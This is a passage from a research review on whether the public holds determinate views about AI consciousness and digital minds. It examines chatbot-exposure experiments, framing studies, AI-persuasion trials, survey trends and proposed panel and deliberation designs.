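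Experiments provide more direct evidence. Colombatto and colleagues cite one by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone in which reading as few as three of ChatGPT's answers increased the mental capacities people attributed to it. In a Psychology Today column about the team's 2026 paper on exposure, one of the researchers suggests that familiarity may make chatbots seem less like tools and more like social actors. Months of use could have a different effect from reading three answers.

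Colombatto and colleagues' study also included a small experiment that randomised whether people rated ChatGPT before or after a quiz in which they received advice supposedly from it. Those who took the quiz first gave an average consciousness rating of 24.2, compared with 18.7 for those who rated first. The difference was barely statistically significant, and a second analysis was inconclusive. The advice was also only the name of a country, so the exchange barely resembled a conversation.

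*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants answered 22 questions about how much experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness they saw in Replika or the games. The researchers averaged the answers into a score for anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something nonhuman.

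Despite the random assignment, these scores don't show whether using Replika makes people see more mind in it. Participants did not rate Replika on day 1 because they had not used it yet, so there is no baseline. The other group rated the word games instead, so its ratings don't show what people would have thought of Replika without using it. Some people in that group attributed mental states to the games, which suggests that answers to such questions can reflect a loose way of speaking as well as a belief.

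Among the 78 people in the study who completed the Replika condition, those who had said on day 1 that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to tended to anthropomorphise it more over the following weeks (a correlation of 0.40). The corresponding correlation for the word games was 0.07. Loneliness made practically no difference. If people who want company also seek out chatbots, chatbot use could correlate with perceived consciousness even if use had no effect.

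Chatbot use might also strengthen the desire for company. The Replika group reported a stronger desire than the word-game group on days 7 and 14 (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale), but not on day 21.

Other researchers have followed users over several weeks without directly measuring beliefs about sentience. For example, *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports that people with AI companions at first saw a new chatbot much as they saw their companion. By week two, the difference between how they saw the two had grown significantly on 16 of 22 measures, so first impressions of a chatbot may partly reflect experience with another one.

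In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants chatted with an AI companion called Day for a month, and interviewers then revealed its inner workings in stages. The study examined perceived agency, and a person can think a chatbot steers a conversation without thinking it feels anything. A study proposed in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would, according to the proposal, be the first empirical test of how repeated encounters shape the mental states people attribute to AI. To isolate the effect of use, researchers would need to randomise who uses a chatbot and have everyone rate that same chatbot before and after.

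### Hearing AI described in human terms

Critics argue that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead the public about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes people's views. Between January and May 2026, they recruited US residents with no background in computer science and gave them seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The excerpts were about either large language models or systems that recommend films and products.

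The researchers edited each set of excerpts into two versions with the same substance. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, the team had 718 participants across the four versions. Another 97, in what the team called the "Doomsday" condition, read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

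Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The effect of the language is the average change among people who read the human-like version minus the average change among those who read the neutral version.

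Agreement with statements about losing control fell by about 0.52 points on a five-point scale after participants read human-like language and 0.55 after they read neutral language, so the effect of human-like language was only about 0.03 points. Both averages probably fell because the statements used after the reading were more extreme than those used before it. Participants also ranked how much responsibility AI itself bears for harm from 1 to 3, and the effect on that ranking was about 0.01.

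Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect for seven outcomes, was inconclusive for five, and weakly favoured an effect for the question about teachers.

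A single session of reading the Doomsday articles was enough to change some views. Readers became clearly more negative about AI's impact on society, which the researchers asked about in identical words before and after the reading. Readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but the evidence for this is weaker because the two sets of questions about testing differed and the researchers did not compare the change with that in another group.

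None of the 13 outcomes was about sentience or moral status. Someone who reads that a model "thinks" might see more mind in it without changing their opinion of AI teachers. Hou and colleagues also note that years of exposure could have effects that one session does not.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) asked about minds directly and did find an effect. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos presented language models as machines that predict the next word, as tools for everyday tasks, or as companions that might genuinely connect with people. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

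| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised emotional ratings by about half a point, but the ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale. The overall effect remained when the team left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

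These results are compatible with Hou and colleagues' findings. Hou and colleagues changed only the language, whereas the companion video made a claim about what language models can do. Viewers who believed that claim had a reason to give higher ratings. The two teams also measured different opinions, so it is still unclear whether human-like language alone would affect beliefs about AI's mental capacities.

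Watching any of the videos also raised people's confidence in their ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale, although their average ratings were about the same as those of people who watched nothing. Confidence is therefore an imperfect sign that someone held a view before a study began.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants in August 2025, and the companion video had a similar effect. This time, participants also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated language models' cognitive capacities after working with Theta gave an average rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them first. The tool video group showed a similar drop, but there was no significant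 difference across all the groups combined. People may therefore attribute less mind to AI after using it if it performs badly.

### Being argued with

In their study of "digital humans" (simulated people), Allen and Caviola also tested whether an AI could change people's minds. About 400 US adults first rated digital humans and chimpanzees on how much they could suffer and how bad it would be to harm them. A rating of 100 meant the same as for a typical human.

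GPT-4o then argued with each participant over four rounds of conversation. For a randomly chosen half, it argued that harming a digital human would be as wrong as harming a biological one. For the rest, it made the same case for chimpanzees. Participants then saw their original answers and could change them.

| Rating | Before | After | Share of the distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humans: how bad harm is | 44.4 | 56.9 | 22% |
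| Digital humans: capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 | 22% |
| Chimpanzees: how bad harm is | 83.9 | 87.6 | 23% |
| Chimpanzees: capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 21% |

Participants' moral concern for digital humans rose by 12.5 points, more than three times the increase for chimpanzees. But ratings of chimpanzees had much less room to rise, and both sets of ratings moved about a fifth of the way to the maximum (last column). The results therefore give little reason to think that views about digital humans are easier to change.

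The averages also don't show how differently participants responded to the conversation. Their ratings of harm to digital humans became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 36 to 39. If everyone had moved 22% of the way to 100, it would have fallen to about 28. Some people must have changed their ratings a lot while others barely moved or became more sceptical.

People who change their minds after an argument may also have held a definite view beforehand, since it is reasonable to revise a view on hearing a good new argument. On average, participants rated how far GPT-4o raised points they had not considered at 4.4 out of 7, and those who gave higher ratings tended to change their views more. Lima and colleagues' corrective messages about robot rights may have worked similarly.

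Most of the participants' replies to GPT-4o were about whether the beings could suffer, and the researchers think changed beliefs about suffering explain part of the shift in moral concern. They attribute 5.9 points of the shift for chimpanzees to these changed beliefs, which is more than the whole increase of 3.7 points, but only 0.6 points of the shift for digital humans. The two figures are probably swapped, in which case changed beliefs about suffering may explain about half of the shift for digital humans.

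The researchers say that some or much of the effect probably came from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The study compared each change in ratings of a being with the change among people who had discussed the other being. This controls for a general tendency to give higher ratings the second time, but not for a wish to please after hearing a particular argument.

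The researchers measured the shift only at the end of the same survey, so the published results do not show whether it lasted. They planned to contact participants again about a month later. It is also unclear whether the arguments mattered more than the attention of a polite and persistent chatbot. Expert agreement and an emotional bond did little to raise participants' ratings of Emma, but those participants had no chance to argue back.

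### The trend among US adults

In AIMS, the share of US adults who thought that sentient AI already existed stayed near one in five from 2021 to 2024. It was 18.8% in 2023 and 17% in the main 2024 sample, a difference well within sampling error. The spread of ChatGPT should have raised this share if using chatbots or hearing about them steadily convinced people that AI is sentient.

Some other attitudes did change after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 results from 2021 and 2023 and found nine significant changes after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Without that adjustment, chance would produce about five significant changes. People saw more mind in current AIs, especially the ability to think analytically, and felt more threatened by AI. They also thought sentient AI was more likely to arrive within 100 years and reported more exposure to stories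 and news about AI.

In her later summary of the survey, Pauketat writes that moral concern for AI welfare increased significantly. Among specific types of AI, however, the 2023 report highlights a significant increase only for animal-like companion robots. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect and support for welfare standards to protect them both fell slightly, but not significantly. People may have become both more willing to see minds in AI and more wary of it.

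The increase in mind perception may not have lasted. The four averages from the main 2023 survey have a mean of 48.6 out of 100, compared with the 45.6 that Pauketat and colleagues report for 2024. The comparison is rough because only the 2023 figures are weighted to match the population.

Two other series also show no steady increase. Between July 2023 and summer 2024, average ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness fell from 25.6 to 21.5. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that differences between their samples explain the fall. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ratings of language models' cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, while ratings of emotional capacities hardly changed. The team had changed how it screened participants, so differences between samples may partly explain that fall too. None of these figures is more recent than August 2025.

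The share of people who think AI is sentient can stay flat even when many individuals change their views. Suppose that 10 in every 100 people grow close to a companion chatbot and start to think that AI is sentient, while another 10 learn how language models work and stop thinking so. A fifth of the population has changed its mind, but the overall share is the same.

The limits for wording experiments also apply to changes over time. If the AIMS samples represent the same population, between 1.8% and 35.8% of people started or stopped saying yes from 2023 to 2024.

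The simplest explanation is still that most people did not change their minds. To test this, researchers would have to interview the same people in several different years. They would also have to repeat the questions within weeks to see how much people's answers vary when their views have not changed.

### What experts expect the public to believe

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked their panel of experts what share of citizens would believe, ten years after the first digital mind is created, that digital minds exist. They used "digital mind" in the narrow sense and told the experts to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The 51 experts who answered gave a median estimate of 60% and a mean of 62.5%.

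The forecast depends on that assumption, so it is not a prediction that 60% of people will believe in digital minds by 2050. Caviola and Saad also warn that their panel probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. But the digital minds researchers gave a lower median (55%) than the philosophers, cognitive scientists and social scientists (66%), so they did not produce the high figure.

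Some experts expected belief to spread because people would become attached to AIs that behave like humans and, unlike animals, can argue for their own moral status. Others expected resistance from people who feel threatened by AI, profit from using it, or think that only living things can be conscious. Companies may also train AIs not to claim experiences. One expert suggested that belief could stay flat even as AI becomes much more capable, because people might raise their standards for what counts as a mind.

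A majority of 60% would be a large change from the AIMS results. Even if everyone who was unsure in the main 2024 sample switched to yes, the total would be 55%, so some people who now say no would also have to change their minds.

People could believe that digital minds exist without taking their interests seriously. The same experts expected the typical citizen to underestimate how much digital minds could collectively benefit or suffer. Their median answer was 2 on a scale where 1 meant a strong underestimate and 4 meant roughly accurate.

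## From unstable answers to the absence of a determinate view

Survey answers about digital minds vary so much that many respondents may have had no view to report. Set out in full, the argument for that conclusion is:

1. Someone with a determinate view on a question gives the same answer however researchers word it.
2. Answers about digital minds change with the wording.
3. The changes do not come from differences in the thing described, the response scale or the sample.
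4. Therefore, many people have no determinate view about digital minds.

The argument has to be made separately for each question, because a person can be sure that torturing a sentient AI is wrong and have no idea what to think about mind uploading. It also requires evidence that many individuals change their answers, which averages alone may not reveal.

Dreksler and colleagues nearly make this argument about their own survey. They warn that respondents may have thought little about subjective experience in AI beforehand, which could make their answers less stable. They add that respondents may understand mental capacities differently from philosophers and scientists of mind, and that emphasising pleasure and pain may make people more sceptical. Answers may also be a poor guide to what people do or how much they care, and the forecasts are better evidence of current attitudes than of future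 technology. None of these limits implies that people have no views. Someone who misunderstands a term, for example, can hold a firm view and still give an answer that doesn't reflect it.

### Ordinary opinions are unstable too

By definition, a person with a determinate view would give the same answer however the question was worded, but perhaps few ordinary opinions are that definite. In 1985, at least 45% of Americans would have answered a question about public spending differently if it had mentioned "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor", or the reverse. It would be odd to conclude that nearly half the country had no view about helping the poor. If opinions on welfare fail this test, it is much less interesting that opinions on digital minds fail it too.

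Even people's reports about themselves are unstable. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) introduces 13 questions about how critically people think when they use AI. Participants answered them twice, one or two weeks apart. After two weeks, total scores correlated at 0.65. Agreement on individual questions ranged from 0.36 to 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their answer exactly.

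If we split the answers to each question at the middle and assume that they follow a bell curve, between 62% and 72% of people would fall on the same side both times. By Converse's coin-flipping calculation, only 23% to 44% of people would then have a fixed view of their own habits. People surely know more about their habits than that, so the calculation must be counting some ordinary imprecision as the absence of a view. Total scores were also steadier than answers to most of the individual questions, as we would expect if much of the instability were measurement error, which partly cancels out in a total.

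The best reply is that a view can be determinate without being exact. Someone whose estimate of the chance that ChatGPT is conscious drifts between 45% and 55% will sometimes say that ChatGPT is more likely conscious than not and sometimes deny it, but will always agree that the chance is above 10%. We could call this view determinate to within ten points, and then ask whether changes in wording shift people's answers by more than that, or by more than they do on familiar subjects.

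The evidence for such a comparison is mixed. AIMS respondents chose "no opinion" about three times as often on items about AI as on items about animals and the environment. But when GPT-4o argued with people about the moral status of digital humans or chimpanzees, ratings of both moved about a fifth of the way to the maximum. People may be less likely to have an opinion about digital minds than about animals, but those who do have one may hold it at least as firmly.

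### Few surveys ask the same person twice

Most differences between surveys are differences between people. Although Anthis and colleagues call AIMS longitudinal, each wave recruits new respondents, so it can show that the population's attitudes changed but not who changed their mind.

Randomly assigning people to different wordings solves part of this problem, and the cleanest such experiments have found little difference. Hou and colleagues found that human-like language had almost no effect on opinions about AI, and Dreksler and colleagues got similar median dates from two forecasting formats. Individuals' answers could still be unstable, since switches in opposite directions can cancel out. The results also don't establish that equivalent wordings change answers about sentience, which Hou and colleagues did not ask about.

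Hou and colleagues' data could partly fill this gap. They asked the same people several identically worded questions before and after the reading, including whether AI will match human doctors and whether it is good for society. They also published the anonymised answers, so other researchers could count how many people changed theirs after reading the neutral text. But the session took 38 minutes on average, so people may have remembered their earlier answers. The text may also have given some of them a reason to change their minds.

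A defender of the argument can reply that some people contradict themselves within a single questionnaire, which is evidence that doesn't depend on comparing different people. In AIMS 2023, at least 13.8% of respondents called sentient AI impossible but didn't choose "never" when asked when it would arrive. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, at least 44% of respondents must have agreed with two incompatible statements about the timing of safeguards.

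Someone with a clear view could still contradict themselves by reading carelessly. To check for this, researchers could show people their two conflicting answers and ask which one they want to withdraw. People who immediately withdraw the same answer each time researchers repeat the exercise probably had a view, while those who can't choose, or who choose differently next time, probably did not.

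### Most of the large gaps have other explanations

The argument's weakest claim is that content, scales and samples do not explain the changes. The gap between 67% and about 20% on whether existing AI is conscious or sentient can arise entirely from how researchers count cautious answers. The choice of panel accounts for nine points of the disagreement over a ban. Emma's ratings rose when she changed from an imitation of a human into a copy of a brain or a former human, and that difference could matter to someone with a firm theory of consciousness.

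A small change can also turn a question about impressions into one about facts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made some versions warm and personal and others cold and formal by adjusting the language model's internal activity.

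Afterwards, people who had used the warm versions scored about 11 points higher than users of the cold ones on whether AI *seems* conscious. They scored only about 5 points higher on whether AI really is conscious, has emotions and feels pleasure and pain, and most participants still believed that it was not truly conscious. People can consistently say that AI seems conscious but isn't, just as they can say that a straight stick looks bent in water.

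Published summaries sometimes describe an impression as a belief. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 36.3% of people in an international survey had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. The organization's *How the World Lives with AI* describes one in three as believing that their AI might be conscious. Someone who briefly felt understood by a chatbot would count towards the 36.3% even if they didn't believe it might be conscious.

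Kirk and colleagues' research also suggests that beliefs about AI consciousness are not extremely fragile. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation with one of the chatbots. When the team asked them a month later whether AI was really conscious, the difference between users of the warm and cold versions was less than a point and not statistically significant. The conversation could still have had an effect that faded within the month. Both trials measured these beliefs only at the end, so they can't show how individuals' answers changed.

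These objections do not account for every effect. Support for banning sentient AI was seven points higher when the survey focused on risk, although the statement was the same. Reminding British participants that extinction would end humanity's future doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Both results have complications, but they are better evidence that people lack a determinate view than the much larger, more widely reported gaps.

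A defender can also point out that a change in content explains an answer only if the respondent thinks the change matters. People who rated a friend with a replaced brain above an exact digital copy may have had a theory about continuous memory, or may have just liked the friend more. Researchers have not shown participants both descriptions and asked them to justify the difference. So we can't infer from these results whether people have determinate views.

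### Three other ways to read the results

Many people may believe that an AI should be protected if it suffers, but be unsure whether a given system does. Dreksler and colleagues' results fit this reading, since support for protecting an AI's welfare was almost twice as high if the AI had subjective experience.

This can't be the whole explanation, because even when the question stated that the AI had subjective experience, 32% opposed protection and a quarter took neither side. Some of that quarter may have wanted to know more, such as whether the AI could suffer or only see. Others may have rejected the premise, as many participants did when researchers told them that digital humans would have the same capacity for suffering as biological ones.

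A second possibility is that a minority of people are sure that AI can feel, another minority are sure that it can't, and the rest have no view. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports this kind of spread for the more advanced versions of Emma.

In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public's estimates of the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2100 fit this pattern well. They had a mean of 58% and a standard deviation of 36 points. If everyone had picked a random number from 0 to 100, the standard deviation would have been about 29 points, so more answers were near the ends than random guessing would produce. If 24% of people were certain that AI would have subjective experience by then, 9% were certain that it would not, and the other 67% picked a random number, the mean would be 57.5%, the standard deviation 36 points and the median 61%, close to the actual median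 of 60%.

This match does not prove that two thirds of the public were guessing, since people with definite but varied probabilities could produce the same figures. People who guess may also prefer round numbers like 0, 50 and 100, which would increase the spread. But on the question about 2024, three quarters of respondents gave 25% or less, so at most a third can have picked a number at random, even if everybody else answered 25% or less. The public may therefore have much more definite views about present AI than about AI at the end of the century.

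**Stable rankings with unstable thresholds.** People may also rank beings consistently by how much of a mind they have, or how much concern they deserve, without knowing where to set a threshold. British adults attributed pain to dogs more often than to ants, and to ants more often than to AI. Ladak and Caviola's American participants, using a different scale, rated chimpanzees above ants and ants above ChatGPT. Across surveys, people see more thinking than feeling in AI, even though the surveys' average ratings for feeling differ by 20 points.

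Someone with a stable ranking has a partial view. That may be enough to say that a brain copy deserves more concern than a video game character, but not to decide whether the brain copy should have legal rights, because a law needs a threshold. The evidence also comes from averages, which can hide individual disagreement. If half of respondents put brain copies far above game characters and the other half put them slightly below, brain copies will still score higher on average.

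Different readings could be right about different people, or about the same person on different questions. For each main result, the table gives the reading it favours and the chief reason for doubt.

| Result | Reading it favours | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 67% attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT, but about one in five call existing AI sentient | None, since counting methods can explain it | People may have read the slider differently |
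| At least 13.8% in AIMS call sentient AI impossible but do not answer "never" | No determinate view | The question invited a guess |
| At least 44% of the public support safeguards both now and only later | No determinate view | Many may have missed the condition |
| Support for a ban is 62% in a survey about morality and 69% in one about risk | No determinate view, for at least 7% | The team did not randomise the surveys |
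| A reminder of the long term doubles the share who find extinction uniquely bad | No determinate view, for at least 20% | The reminder contained some new information |
| Subjective experience raises support for protecting AI from 22% to 43% | Conditional views | Opinion stays divided when the question states the fact |
| The public wants 67% confidence before giving AI moral consideration, but puts the chance for existing AI at 5% (medians) | Conditional views | "Moral consideration" is vague |
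| Ratings of advanced versions of Emma range from very low to very high | Firm minorities, unformed middle | Each person rated one version once |
| Forecasts for 2100 are more spread out than random answers | Firm minorities, unformed middle | Round numbers also increase the spread |
| Brain copies rank first and game characters last for moral concern | Stable rankings | Averages may hide individual rankings |
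| Support falls from respect to legal rights to political rights | Stable rankings | The items grant different things |
| Human-like language barely changes opinions about AI | Determinate views | Individual changes may cancel out, and no question was about sentience |

The evidence that people lack views is mostly about whether they read carefully or had a particular consideration in mind. The evidence that they have conditional views and stable rankings comes from more questions and is more consistent across surveys. It is therefore more likely that much of the public has partial views than no views, although partial views may leave many policy questions open.

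### Whether knowledge brings agreement

If people lack views because they know little about AI, those who know more should have more definite views, and perhaps agree more with one another. Dreksler and colleagues' sample of AI researchers allows a comparison with the public. The table gives the mean answer to each question, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Question | Public | AI researchers |
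|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 16% (24) | 12% (22) |
| Chance by 2034 | 36% (32) | 34% (32) |
| Chance by 2100 | 58% (36) | 61% (34) |
| Chance that we could tell if an AI had it | 57% (28) | 55% (31) |
| Confidence needed to give an AI moral consideration | 62% (30) | 60% (27) |
| Confidence in own forecasts, from 0 to 100 | 53 (28) | 52 (27) |

The researchers disagreed with one another about as much as members of the public did, and were no more confident in their forecasts. They were more united than the public against a government ban, which 66% of them opposed. They were split on regulating such systems now, with 41% in favour and 40% against, whereas most of the public supported it.

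People can know how to build AI without having thought much about consciousness, so these figures are better evidence about technical knowledge than about reflection. Philosophers have reflected more, and they also disagree. *AI rights will divide us* reports a survey in which 39% of philosophers thought future AI systems could be conscious and 27% thought this implausible.

Caviola and Saad's panel of specialists leaned strongly towards the view that digital minds are possible in principle. But in the PRISM interview, Caviola says he does not know whether studying the subject makes people think digital minds are more likely or whether people who already think so choose to study it. The AI researchers' similar forecasts offer some reassurance, because their invitation did not mention consciousness. He also says some specialists were very reluctant to give numbers, and that he and Saad more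 or less forced them to guess. Even people who have studied digital minds may therefore have no precise probability to report.

Disagreement among experts is not evidence that each expert lacks a view. Two philosophers who have defended opposite theories for thirty years would probably give very stable answers. But expert disagreement is a reason to doubt that the public would reach a single answer if it learned more. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* argues that we should not expect convergence, because consciousness is hard to define and impossible to measure directly, economic and political incentives pull in opposite directions, and AI's outward behaviour can suggest something different from its inner workings.

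### What deliberation has shown so far

No citizens' assembly or deliberative poll (a survey taken before and after a structured discussion) seems to have addressed AI consciousness itself. The nearest examples are about chatbots and AI agents.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported on a forum, held with Meta, in which people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots, including how human-like the chatbots should be. Some opinions changed substantially after the discussions. Yadav's *Public Attitudes Toward AI in Saudi Arabia* also found significant shifts in opinion after a forum whose preliminary survey covered personalisation, transparency and autonomy.

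These shifts show that time and discussion can change opinions about AI, but not whether people had definite opinions before. To find out, organisers would have to survey participants at least twice before the forum. People whose answers were stable until the discussion and then changed probably revised a real view. People whose answers already varied between the earlier surveys may have formed their first view during the discussion.

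The Collective Intelligence Project also describes its survey interface as deliberative, because it uses AI to find out what people think and why. Explaining an answer may make people think harder, but it is not the same as hearing objections and answering again.

### Finding a view and making one

Someone who leaves an assembly convinced that brain copies should have legal protection may have discovered that this follows from things she already believed. For example, she may always have thought that suffering matters wherever it occurs and that minds depend on information processing, but never connected the two. Another participant may have arrived with no idea how to weigh a human-like mind against the lack of a living body, and formed his view during the discussion. He might have formed a different view if he had talked with other people.

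*Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, suggests that deliberation may help society to "discover or construct" areas of agreement about AI consciousness. Convergence would not show which had happened, because people with no prior views could all adopt the same view after hearing the same persuasive speaker.

Organisers could investigate this by measuring people's general commitments in advance and randomly assigning them to discussion groups. If the commitments predicted people's final views whichever group they were in, people largely held those views already and discovered them through discussion. If the group was the better predictor, people formed their views together during the discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) provides some evidence of group influence in deliberation on other subjects. The support that participants expressed for a position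 strongly predicted how their group's opinion shifted, especially when they justified it well. The novelty of their arguments did not strengthen this relationship. Such a result could reflect both the discovery and the formation of views, since a well-justified argument may remind some people of what they already believe and win over others who are undecided.

The difference also affects what it means to consult the public. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed a framework for policy on systems that may be sentient, based on the principle that the public should authorise all significant moral judgements. In *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, West (2026) objects that the framework leaves some of these judgements to scientists who do not answer to the public. West would instead use formal methods of gathering expert opinion that make the experts' value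 judgements explicit.

If the public has no prior view on such a judgement, authorising it cannot mean checking it against what people already think. The authorisation may still have value, just as a jury's verdict does even though the jury had no view about the defendant's guilt before the trial. But a view that an assembly forms while deliberating is not evidence of what the rest of the public believes.

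### Studies that would decide between the readings

Four kinds of study would do most to show whether people have determinate views, and researchers have only partly carried them out.

| Study | What it would reveal | Done for digital minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people again after a few weeks | How many repeat their answers | Partly, for how human-like Replika users find it |
| Randomly assign equivalent wordings | How much wording alone matters | Yes for AI's effects on society and for forecasting formats, but not for most questions about sentience or rights |
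| Measure how strongly people hold their attitudes | Whether the people who switch are those with weak attitudes | Only in part, through ratings of confidence |
| Hold a deliberation and ask again later | Whether reflection leads each person to a lasting answer | Apparently not on AI consciousness |

Guingrich and Graziano came closest to a study that asks the same people the same questions again, but their participants kept using Replika between surveys, so any change could reflect what they had learned about it. The study of repeated encounters proposed in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* would have the same problem unless some participants have no encounters between surveys. The Sentience Institute ran another wave of AIMS and a supplement in 2025, and could ask some of those respondents the questions again.

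Confidence alone is a poor measure of attitude strength, since even a short video about language models can raise it. Researchers could also ask people how important the issue is to them, how much they have thought about it and whether they feel torn. They could then check which of these measures predict stable answers.

A single panel study could cover most of this. Researchers would ask people whether particular AI systems are sentient, how society should treat an AI that definitely suffers, and how they would rank several kinds of mind. A month later, half the sample would answer the same questions and half would answer equivalent ones in other words. The readings lead to different predictions:

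- If people have no views, their answers should be unstable even when the question states the facts, and so should their rankings.
- If they have conditional views, their answers about an AI that definitely suffers should be stable, while their answers about real chatbots move.
- If there are firm minorities and an unformed middle, people who gave extreme answers should mostly repeat them, and the rest should switch.
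- If rankings are stable and thresholds are not, people should put the minds in the same order even when their ratings rise or fall.

A small study could detect a large effect of wording. If 80% of people repeated their answer under the same wording and 60% did under the equivalent wording, about 80 people in each half of the sample would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 75% and 70% would take about 1,250 people in each half, roughly the size of a wave of AIMS.

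Some of the panel could then attend a deliberation, with the order of the arguments randomised. Researchers would survey them at the end and again several months later, alongside panel members who had not attended. Participants who heard the case for AI consciousness first might end up more convinced than those who heard it last. If that difference persisted, their final views would depend partly on the order of the arguments.
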